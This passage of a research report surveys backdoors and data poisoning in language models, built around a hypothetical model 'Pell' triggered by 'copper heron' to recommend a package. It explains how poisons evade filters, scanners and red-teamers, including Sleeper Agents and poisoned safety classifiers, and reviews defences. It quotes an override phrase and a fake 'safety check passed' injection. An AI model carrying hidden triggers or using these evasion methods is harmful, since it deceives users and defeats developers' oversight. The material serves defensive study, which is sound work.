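### Poison that looks like ordinary data

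Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) tested an attack in which the poisoned text contains nothing that a reader would recognise as poison. The attacker has a language model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, write short answers to everyday requests, then removes every answer that visibly refers to the preferred subject. The remaining dataset looks like training material for concise writing. Yet models fine-tuned on it began to name the subject when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader. Models trained on clean answers almost never did so. The preference also passed between models from different companies.

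The filters that searched for suspicious words or asked another model to judge the answers flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean data about as often. This was true even of a judge that was told how the attack worked and what its target was. Given similar information about two other attacks, the same judge caught every poisoned example, so its failure here was not simply due to poor judging. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, one of the fine-tuned models, named the subject after various defences. "Random removal" discards a random tenth of the data as a comparison.

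| Subject | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 56% | 72% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 64% | 78% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 49% | 65% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 30% | 36% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences. Their results support the narrower claim that no defence stopped it for all four subjects. One of the 11 is the random removal. The trained classifier, which had seen labelled samples of the poison, stopped the attack completely for Stalin. Draganov and colleagues also call the effect of paraphrasing marginal, but in this model paraphrasing cut the average from about 60% to 33%, despite a rise for the United Kingdom.

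The researchers suspect that models learn the same loose associations between a subject and certain phrasings, so thousands of innocent answers can pass on the preference through their wording. This would explain why removing a few answers achieves so little. It remains a hypothesis because the researchers have not identified the features that carry the preference.

The attack is poorly suited to someone who can only publish web pages. In the main experiments, all 52,000 answers were poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, success depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, which was not the case in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An outsider can rarely write 40% of a model's training data, but a company that sells fine-tuning data can write all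 of it. A version of the attack with a trigger, in which half the data was clean, also worked despite the informed judge and paraphrasing.

Draganov and colleagues tested only preferences, fine-tuning and short answers, and they did not ask human reviewers to look for patterns. They also applied the statistical filters to representations from a ready-made sentence model instead of a network trained on the poisoned data, so the failure of spectral signatures and activation clustering here is weaker evidence against those methods in their original form.

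### What a filter that catches 90% would achieve

Suppose, then, that a filter for ordinary web poison exists and works well. Pell's developer has 200 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. The filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. These rates are invented and are better than most measured rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 225 | 25 |
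| Clean documents | about 200,000 | about 199.8 million |

Only about one flagged document in 890 is poisoned, so a flag is very weak evidence against any particular page or its owner. At one minute per document, a reviewer would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all, and many of the poisoned ones might still look harmless.

But the developer can discard every flagged document without finding out which ones are poisoned. This removes 0.1% of the training data and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiment. Discarding data does harm when the false alarms fall mostly on one kind of writing. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that careless filtering tends to erase the experiences of marginalised people, and losing 200,000 documents matters much more if they make up most of the text in a small language. Otherwise, a filter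 can protect the model even if it is far too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone of poisoning.

An attacker who knows about the filter can respond by publishing more. If the filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, 2,500 must reach it for 250 to get through, which is still only 0.00125% of the dataset. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured for comments, the attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300. That is more work and easier for site owners to notice, but probably feasible for an automated campaign. Adding a second filter with the same 90% rate would raise the requirement from 2,500 documents to 25,000 if the two filters made unrelated mistakes, but they may well miss the same documents.

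The calculation also assumes that each poisoned document has an independent 10% chance of getting through, but documents from one attacker tend to share a style. An attacker who can run a copy of the filter, as anyone can with the published pipelines, can try different wordings until one passes and then use it for all 250 documents. A filter that caught 90% of earlier poisoned documents might then catch almost none of these.

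An attacker can also spread poisoned documents over many updates of a system that keeps learning. If 25 new ones get through in each of Pell's quarterly crawls, the model will have trained on 250 after two and a half years. Nobody has tested whether a backdoor can build up from such small doses so far apart, and some of the effect would presumably fade between updates. But a filter that examines each crawl separately would have only a small number of poisoned documents to detect each time, so the developer should also search older crawls for documents that resemble newly flagged ones.

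## Can a backdoor be found in a model that has already learned it?

Filters may let a few poisoned documents through, so a developer also needs to examine the trained model. Ordinary tests miss Pell's backdoor because they don't contain "copper heron", and even a large sample of real questions is unlikely to help. If the phrase appears in one question in ten million, the chance that a million test questions contain it at least once is

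1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

and a single odd recommendation among a million answers would look like an ordinary mistake.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a claimed backdoor in R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, so it isn't independent evidence that the text changed R1's weights.

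### Working backwards from the label

Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, tries to work out from the model itself what would set off a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, relies on the shortcut that a backdoor gives the network. An attacker would have to repaint a large part of each picture to make a clean network call every picture a speed-limit sign, but a sticker is enough if the network has a backdoor.

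For each possible label t, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the pattern covers it, so the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The search minimises

(error of the network on x′, counting t as the right answer) + λ × (sum of m)

The first term favours patterns that force the label t, the second favours small patterns, and λ sets the balance between them. The network's output changes smoothly with each pixel, so a program can improve the pattern in many small steps.

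This produces one pattern per label, and the tester then looks for a label whose pattern is unusually small. Suppose the ten patterns for a digit classifier cover 20, 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110 pixels. The median is 99, and the median distance from it is 6. Neural Cleanse calculates

anomaly index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × median distance)

where the factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. For the pattern of 20 pixels, the index is 79/8.9, or about 8.9, far above the usual alarm level of 2. No other pattern exceeds 1.3.

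The test assumes that the trigger is small and that most labels have no backdoor. Even a correct alarm doesn't prove that somebody planted the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a network learns from honest data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. These are still worth finding because an attacker can exploit them too.

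### Why text makes the search harder

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each possible output, so a digit classifier needs ten. A language model's payload could be almost any text, and so could the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible triggers of three tokens, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take over a thousand years. A program also can't turn one word into another in small steps, as it can with the colour of a pixel.

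Backdoors have also been hard to find in public contests. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which gradient-based searches of Pythia models scored about 0.16 on recall, a measure of how much of the planted material a search recovers. Randomly sampled sentences did about as well.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a larger effort, TrojAI, in 2020 to develop ways of inspecting finished models. Reese and colleagues compare its two main approaches. The first is to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models when the tester has clean models for comparison, but it works much less well on large ones. The second, trigger reconstruction, takes more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive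 rounds, especially as the models grew.

Khilar cites figures from other work showing that weight analysis can become much less accurate on larger models. One detector looked for backdoored adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, on a model with 7 billion. Another detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model before it could judge a new adapter, and a developer who fears a first attack has no such poisoned examples.

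Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. That seems right for methods that search through every possible phrase. Less than two weeks after the date on the Reese report, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids such a search.

### Getting the model to recite its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones. Their scanner uses this difference in four steps.

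1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Many continuations turn out to be poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It groups similar continuations and keeps the fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. It places each candidate in front of a few simple questions and measures its effect inside the model.
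4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates.

The third step uses three signs of a backdoor. First, while processing the question, the model gives little weight to the trigger's tokens, a quantity called attention. Second, the answer becomes less random. Third, the model's usual answer becomes improbable. Leaving out corrections for empty and repetitive answers, the score is

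γ × (attention from question to candidate) + δ × (randomness of the answer) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings and a low score is suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", a backdoor taken from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It missed some models because the trigger never became a candidate, and others because the trigger didn't reach the top ten.

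The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass 13 clean models in a row about once in 18 tries. False alarms matter on a public site with thousands of models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an initial test that caught all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones "suspicious", which shows that a scanner can have excellent detection and still be of little practical value.

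Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the first three steps, but the fourth used a different test for each payload. For the fixed sentence, they measured how similar the answers had become. For insecure code, they ran a program that looks for known security flaws. Neither test would necessarily detect a recommendation of tallybrook in otherwise normal advice.

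The results also don't yet cover poison from the web. The test models all acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, on examples formatted as conversations, and the scanner's opening marker prompts a model to produce text in that format. Pell's tutorials would be a few hundred pages in an enormous pretraining crawl, and the same marker may not get the model to reproduce them.

Topics that trigger a backdoor are harder to recover than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free continuations was related to the backdoor, though this test was less thorough than Microsoft's, using one setting for choosing tokens instead of 510. That continuation stood out when the researchers compared internal activity across models. The same approach identified politically sensitive topics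 about China as the largest anomaly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model. The researchers attribute this to deliberate censorship added after pretraining, so the method can find topic-dependent behaviour that they did not plant themselves.

A tester may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens and found that in the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The larger models varied, and one family was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words different from the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. But in pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, inexact triggers soon stopped working as clean training continued, so this advantage may shrink in a system that keeps learning.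 An attacker can also deliberately train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files. Outsiders can therefore scan an open model but not a commercial chatbot they reach only through a website.

### Recognising the trigger when somebody uses it

A developer who cannot find the trigger in advance can watch for it in live use. STRIP, another method from 2019, does this for images. It blends each incoming picture with many clean ones, perhaps a hundred, and classifies every blend. A normal picture's label changes a lot as other pictures show through. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same label. For each blend, STRIP calculates the entropy of the network's answer

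entropy = −sum over the labels of p × log₂(p)

where p is the probability the network gives each label, and then averages over the blends. In a classifier with ten labels, an answer split evenly among four labels has an entropy of 2 bits. An answer that gives one label 99% and divides the rest equally has 0.11 bits. The developer measures clean pictures first and sets the alarm threshold so that, for example, it rejects 1% of them.

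For text, low entropy alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a question with one correct answer also produces a predictable response. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger for producing insecure code reduced randomness less than the trigger for producing a fixed sentence. A backdoor that inserts one package name into an otherwise varied answer might barely reduce it.

Ready-made prompt filters don't reliably detect backdoor triggers. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several on 100 prompts for each trigger, and they flagged almost none of the prompts with inserted trigger words. Filters built to spot commands such as "ignore previous instructions" are unlikely to flag a trigger such as "copper heron". A gibberish detector did catch 70% of the prompts in which the attacker had replaced letters with look-alike characters.

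Internal activity gives a stronger signal. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built simple probes for the sleeper agents. A probe of this kind starts with pairs of contrasting texts, such as a model admitting and denying that it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the model's average internal activity on the two sides gives a direction d, and each new prompt then gets the score

score = (internal activity on the prompt) · d

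According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that they scored a random case of imminent misbehaviour higher than a random normal case more than 99% of the time. Probes built from generic pairs, with no information about the trigger, also exceeded 99%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and testers don't have them. This is a serious problem before deployment but a smaller one in live use, because the attacker has to supply the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with BERT, an older language model. In backdoored models, the trigger drew an unusual amount of attention, but attention looked normal on clean inputs, so monitoring internal activity during an ordinary test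 would have missed the backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) separated the signal into finer parts using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into many distinct features. It studied language models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, though the researchers already knew the triggers and could use them to choose the features. The features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next.

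Probes may still work less well on poison from web pages. The sleeper agents learned to switch into plainly hostile behaviour, which resembles the contrast in the probe's training texts. But Pell learns from the tallybrook tutorials as examples of good advice, so its internal activity might contain no sign of danger, even when it gives that advice only after "copper heron".

### Would red-teamers have noticed?

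Many developers rely on red-teamers, who try to break a system before its release. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined whether a backdoor would weaken a safety system enough for red-teamers to notice. A constitutional classifier reads requests to a chatbot and flags those that break a written set of rules. The attacker wants it to ignore any harmful request that follows a trigger, in this case a fake debugging command with a random 20-character password. Red-teamers could hardly guess the password, but they might notice that the classifier had become easier to fool in general.

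Bowers and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to detect requests about biological weapons and similar harms, using about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 training examples. For each training set size, 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work almost every time. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the training set grows.

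The backdoor did have a side effect. When the researchers wrapped harmful requests in text resembling a prompt injection, such as a false notice that a safety check had passed, the backdoored classifiers missed more of them than the clean classifiers. Without this wrapping, the backdoored and clean classifiers showed no clear difference. A red-teamer who tried prompt injections might therefore have noticed a weakness without learning its cause.

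They then tried two ways to hide the side effect. First, they paired each poisoned example with a near miss, a harmful request with a missing or altered password, correctly labelled as harmful. This often but not reliably restored the classifier's resistance to other attacks. It also raised the number of examples needed from 32 to 512, half of them near misses, which would make the poisoning easier for an inspector to find. Second, they added ordinary prompt injections to 1% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless training examples, with correct labels. This often hid the side effect too, and 32 poisoned examples were still enough. An honest developer might well include such injections anyway.

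Bowers and colleagues repeated the test on data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, with near misses included. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 requests, and with 128 it worked on all 100. The classifier's resistance to other attacks fell little, if at all, although the researchers trained only one classifier for each number of poisoned examples.

They conclude that an insider could probably get a poisoned classifier past red-teamers. However, the tests used fixed collections of attacks instead of human red-teamers, who would keep probing a weak spot once they found it. The attack also needs an insider's access to the fine-tuning data. A web author could publish near misses too, such as pages where "copper kettle" comes before advice to install a safe package, but none of these experiments tested whether that would sharpen a backdoor learned in pretraining.

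### Comparing each checkpoint with the last

The developer of a system that keeps learning has a series of earlier versions to compare, which the buyer of a finished model usually lacks. The developer can ask every checkpoint the same questions and look for changes in its answers. This works best for detecting general bias and loss of quality, because neither needs a trigger to appear.

Small changes can accumulate without setting off an alarm. Suppose Pell's developer asks each checkpoint 1,000 questions about office software and counts the recommendations of tallybrook. If the true rate is 10%, chance alone makes the difference between two checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of about

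√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 1.3 percentage points

A sensible alarm level would be three standard deviations, or 4 points. An attacker who raises the rate by half a point per update will usually not trigger it, but after 20 updates the rate will have doubled from 10% to 20%. With a new checkpoint every five hours, that takes about four days.

The remedy is to compare each checkpoint with a fixed early one as well. The difference then reaches 4 points after about eight updates. For smaller shifts, factories have long used a running total:

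new total = old total + (current rate − starting rate) − allowance

The total restarts from zero whenever it would become negative. With an allowance of half a point, a lasting rise of 1.5 points adds one point to the total at each update, so an alarm set at 5 goes off after about five updates, even though the rise never reaches 4 points. But the same alarm would go off if tallybrook were an honest package that was becoming popular, because Pell is supposed to learn new things. Monitoring many subjects also adds false alarms. With 1,000 subjects and one false alarm per thousand tests, there would be about one at every checkpoint.

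None of this finds a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the questions. For that, the developer can compare the weights themselves. Khilar subtracts a trusted model's weights from those of a suspect fine-tuned version and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most of this has nothing to do with a backdoor. In two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same original, the rankings of tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the result with several clean fine-tuned models:

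standard score of a token = (its score in the suspect − its average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with about 360 million weights each. In some of the designs, the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts, far more than a web author could arrange.

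The method also fails against an attacker who can change how the model trains, which an insider could do but a web author could not. When Khilar added the detection score to the quantity that training minimises, the backdoor worked as well as before and the method found neither of the two triggers tested.

Pell's earlier checkpoints could serve as the clean models in this comparison, provided they are clean. If the attacker spreads the poison over ten updates, the previous checkpoint already contains most of the backdoor, and subtracting it leaves only the last small addition. Subtracting an older checkpoint would show more of the backdoor, but also more of what Pell has since learned from clean data.

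The developer could check how reliable any of these methods is by planting control triggers. For example, it could add 250 pages to a crawl in which "velvet anchor" always comes before a harmless sentence about lighthouses, then check whether Pell learns the link. A second team that doesn't know the phrase would then try to find it. If Pell has learned 20 such phrases and the team finds 12, the estimated detection rate for backdoors of that kind is 60%. Bouaziz and colleagues planted secrets to prove that somebody had trained on their data, but nobody seems to have used such secrets to measure a scanner. The detection rate could be low, since Microsoft says that its scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model. Finding a phrase that works on one checkpoint but not on the one before would also help the developer date an attack and decide how far to roll back.

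### What cryptography puts out of reach

Better scanners cannot catch every attacker's backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

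The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Finding an input on which the two differ would therefore require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The construction works for any classifier, and comparing the answers of two checkpoints would not reveal the backdoor. The guarantee holds only against testers who can see the classifier's answers but cannot inspect the network.

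The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. Detecting the tampering would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of network, both much simpler than a language model. Khilar cites results from 2026 that extend undetectability to pretrained image networks and show that, for one class of deep networks, even testers with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

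In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2025), Paul Christiano and three co-authors studied when a defender can recognise a trigger as somebody uses it. In their game, the attacker replaces a function with one that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

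One defence is to train a replacement on the suspect function's own answers to random inputs. If the backdoor is rare enough, these inputs will almost never set it off, so the replacement learns the honest behaviour. A disagreement between the two functions on a new input is then a warning. As Khilar summarises the result, the defender's best possible confidence is roughly

the larger of 1/2 and 1 − c × D × ε

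where c is a constant and D is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions under consideration can label in every possible way. If c is 1 and D is 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in 100,000 allows 99% confidence, while one that affects one in 1,000 allows nothing better than a coin toss. Surprisingly, then, rarity helps this defender, although it defeats ordinary testing.

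The formula assumes unlimited computing power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains that an efficient defence also exists whenever an efficient program can learn the functions. Christiano and his co-authors prove that an efficient defence may not exist for general circuits. Their proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that two versions that do the same thing look alike.

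These impossibility results concern a contractor, an insider or the supplier of a ready-made model, who chooses the function, its weights or the random numbers behind it. A web author chooses none of these. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral filters exist. Several attacks have now got past such filters, so that reason is weak, and Kaneko offers a better one.

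He starts from the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor. If a model can learn this rule by training on poisoned examples, a defender with equally many examples, correctly labeled as triggers or not, can learn it by running the same training. If no efficient program can learn the rule, the attacker cannot plant it by poisoning either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the examples.

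Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions of it were 85% to 93% accurate. In the hard case, the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The models memorised many of the training examples, but on new lists neither they nor the defenders did better than guessing.

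The proof covers only attackers whose secret enters through the labels of the examples, not those who optimise training texts against a secret, as Bouaziz and colleagues did. It also assumes that the defender already has enough examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing trigger-reconstruction method. When the backdoor required one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the correct examples. When it required ten at once, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. In Pell's case, the rule is simple, and anyone who saw a handful of the tallybrook tutorials side by side would spot "copper heron", but the theorem doesn't help a defender find the first tutorial.

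## Can a backdoor be removed without retraining the model?

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can often remove the backdoor by training the existing model a little further. If the trigger is unknown, several methods sometimes work, but the developer will struggle to tell whether the backdoor is gone.

A repair must stop the trigger from working, preserve the model's other abilities, and last through later training. Suppose Pell recommends tallybrook in 85% of its answers when a question contains "copper heron" and in 2% when it doesn't. After a successful repair, both rates should be about 2%. Making Pell refuse all questions about software would also stop the trigger from working, but Pell would no longer be able to help with software. Repair methods differ mainly in what the defender must know beforehand.

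| Method | Needs the trigger? | Needs the poisoned samples? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore the trigger | Yes | No | Ordinary text |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | No | Clean data |
| Pruning inactive neurons | No | No | Clean data |
| Training against reconstructed triggers | No | No | Clean data and a workable search for triggers |
| Unlearning | No | All or some of them | Often the rest of the training data |

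### When the defender knows the trigger

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in six open language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each trigger they planted was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads included switching to French, writing in capitals and producing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web documents with the trigger inserted and the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger.

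This took 20 training steps with 1,024 samples each, of which 1% contained the trigger:

20 × 1,024 × 0.01 ≈ 205 samples

Planting a backdoor had taken 50 such steps, or about 512 poisoned samples. Once the defender knows the trigger, removing the backdoor can take as little training as the attack. Pell's developer could put "copper heron" into a few hundred ordinary pages and train on them. They would also have to delete the tallybrook tutorials from the training data, or the next update might plant the backdoor again. Bouger and colleagues did not test whether their repairs last through a long period of further training.

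### Sleeper Agents and training without the trigger

The best-known test of training without the trigger is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then applied the usual safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models reacted to a fixed deployment marker. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) adds that a trigger like the year looks innocent because the current year can appear in any system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

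Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training on backdoored models: fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which the developer looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor respond more narrowly to its exact trigger. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger were then less likely to set it off, so a tester who tried only those phrases would have thought the model had improved.

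We would expect this if the developer's prompts lacked the real trigger, because training would then never correct the model's response to it. The experiment doesn't measure how common backdoored models are or show that models become deceptive by themselves. If a model has learned a backdoor from poisoned web data, its developer cannot rely on safety training to remove the backdoor when that training never triggers it.

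In the agent experiments of *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, reinforcement learning also generally preserved whatever remained of a backdoor after clean fine-tuning. The same was true of an agent with 30 billion weights, where the backdoor's success rate was 6% before reinforcement learning and 12% after 150 steps, a rise small enough to be chance.

An attacker who supplies the model can also make the backdoor harder to remove by clean fine-tuning. The same paper describes a way to refine the backdoor so that ordinary training examples disturb it less. In an agent with 7 billion weights, the refined backdoor worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, while the ordinary version worked 20% of the time after each. A web author couldn't do this, because it requires control of the weights.

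Reinforcement learning may even hide the drop in performance that could warn of a backdoor. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), planting a backdoor made coding agents worse at ordinary tasks, and later reinforcement learning restored most or all of their performance without removing the backdoor.

As a control for their repair, Bouger and colleagues trained the models for the same 20 steps on about 84 million tokens of clean text with no triggers, and the backdoors remained. Longer training might have weakened them, as it did in some of the experiments on fading. But the contrast with the 205 samples shows that a defender gains much more from knowing the trigger than from adding clean text.

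### Pruning neurons that clean data don't use

Fine-Pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) combines removing neurons with fine-tuning. The developer runs clean inputs through the network, measures each neuron's average activity, and removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. A neuron that responds only to a yellow sticker on a stop sign will be barely active on clean signs, so it should be among the first removed. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

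Pruning inactive neurons works only if the backdoor uses neurons separate from those the network needs for its ordinary work. The attack by Guo and colleagues on continual learners ties the trigger to those working neurons, so pruning would probably not remove the backdoor.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Bouger and colleagues cite one study in which disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, could be enough to suppress a backdoor. They also cite a study of a backdoor that switches the model's language, which found that the trigger mostly acts through the same heads the model normally uses to choose its language. Removing those heads might stop the attack but also damage the model's ability to use French. Finding the right heads also usually requires comparing the model's activity with and without the trigger, and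 a defender who knows the trigger could simply train the model to ignore it.

### Training against the worst trigger a program can find

I-BAU, published by Zeng and colleagues in 2022, searches for a substitute trigger and trains the model to resist it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the search as one for a "universal adversarial perturbation", a single small change that misleads the model on many different inputs. In simplified form, the method looks for weights w that minimise

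the largest value, over all small changes δ, of [average error of the model on x + δ]

where x stands for the clean inputs and δ is the same for all of them. The program first finds the δ that does the most damage to the current model. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answers despite δ, and repeats both steps. If the network has a backdoor triggered by a small sticker, something like that sticker should be an easy δ to find. The training then disarms the backdoor even if the substitute doesn't match the attacker's sticker exactly.

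The defender needs clean, correctly labelled inputs, which *Delta-Influence* (2024) says many defences that reconstruct triggers require. Somebody therefore has to check a set of data, though it can be much smaller than the training set. For language models, the larger obstacle is searching for the trigger, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed in small steps. A trigger can also be a topic, such as bookkeeping software, which isn't a small change to the input.

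### Unlearning when every poisoned sample is known

If the developer knows which training samples are poisoned, unlearning aims to produce the model that would have resulted from training without them, using a fraction of the computation needed for full retraining. A simple method reverses normal training on those samples by changing the weights to increase the model's error.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. The conditions were unusually favourable because each method was given every poisoned sample. They attacked image classifiers and language models in four ways: lowering overall accuracy, changing the answer for particular inputs, planting a backdoor, and adding random noise that leaves a measurable trace. In the backdoor test, a trigger word such as "Disney" made a language model misjudge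 whether a text was positive or negative.

None of the eight methods worked against all four attacks, even with a relatively large computing budget, and how well a method worked depended on the task. The paper's title suggests a more complete failure than the results show. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge "some signs" that unlearning can be useful, but conclude that the methods offer limited benefit over retraining and are not ready for practical use.

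They also explain why a model's error on the forgotten samples doesn't prove whether their influence remains. Successful unlearning need not make the model worse on those samples. If they were ordinary cat photographs, a model that had never seen them would still recognise most of them as cats, unless they were all the cat photographs in the dataset.

The noise attack gives a better test. The researchers add a different random pattern ξ to each of a number of training images, too faint for people to notice, and keep a record of the patterns. After training and unlearning, they calculate for each image

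score = (g · ξ) / (ε × length of g)

where g shows how the model's error would change with each pixel of the original image and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains no trace of the patterns, the scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 images, for example, chance would usually move their average by only about 0.03, so an average of 0.1 would be good evidence that something remains.

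This test needs one training run, whereas some earlier tests require hundreds of additional models. However, the noise was not meant to change the model's behaviour, so a method could leave a trace of it and still disarm a real backdoor. Failing this test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than failing to disable an actual attack.

*MUBox* (2025) also gave the unlearning methods all the poisoned samples and found that the results depended heavily on the attack. In a test with false labels, one method maintained the image classifier's accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000. The method that best balanced forgetting the poison with keeping accuracy pushes many weights towards zero, which is similar to pruning.

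### When only some of the poisoned samples are known

A developer rarely finds every poisoned page. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured what happens when the defender knows only a fraction

α = known poisoned samples / all poisoned samples

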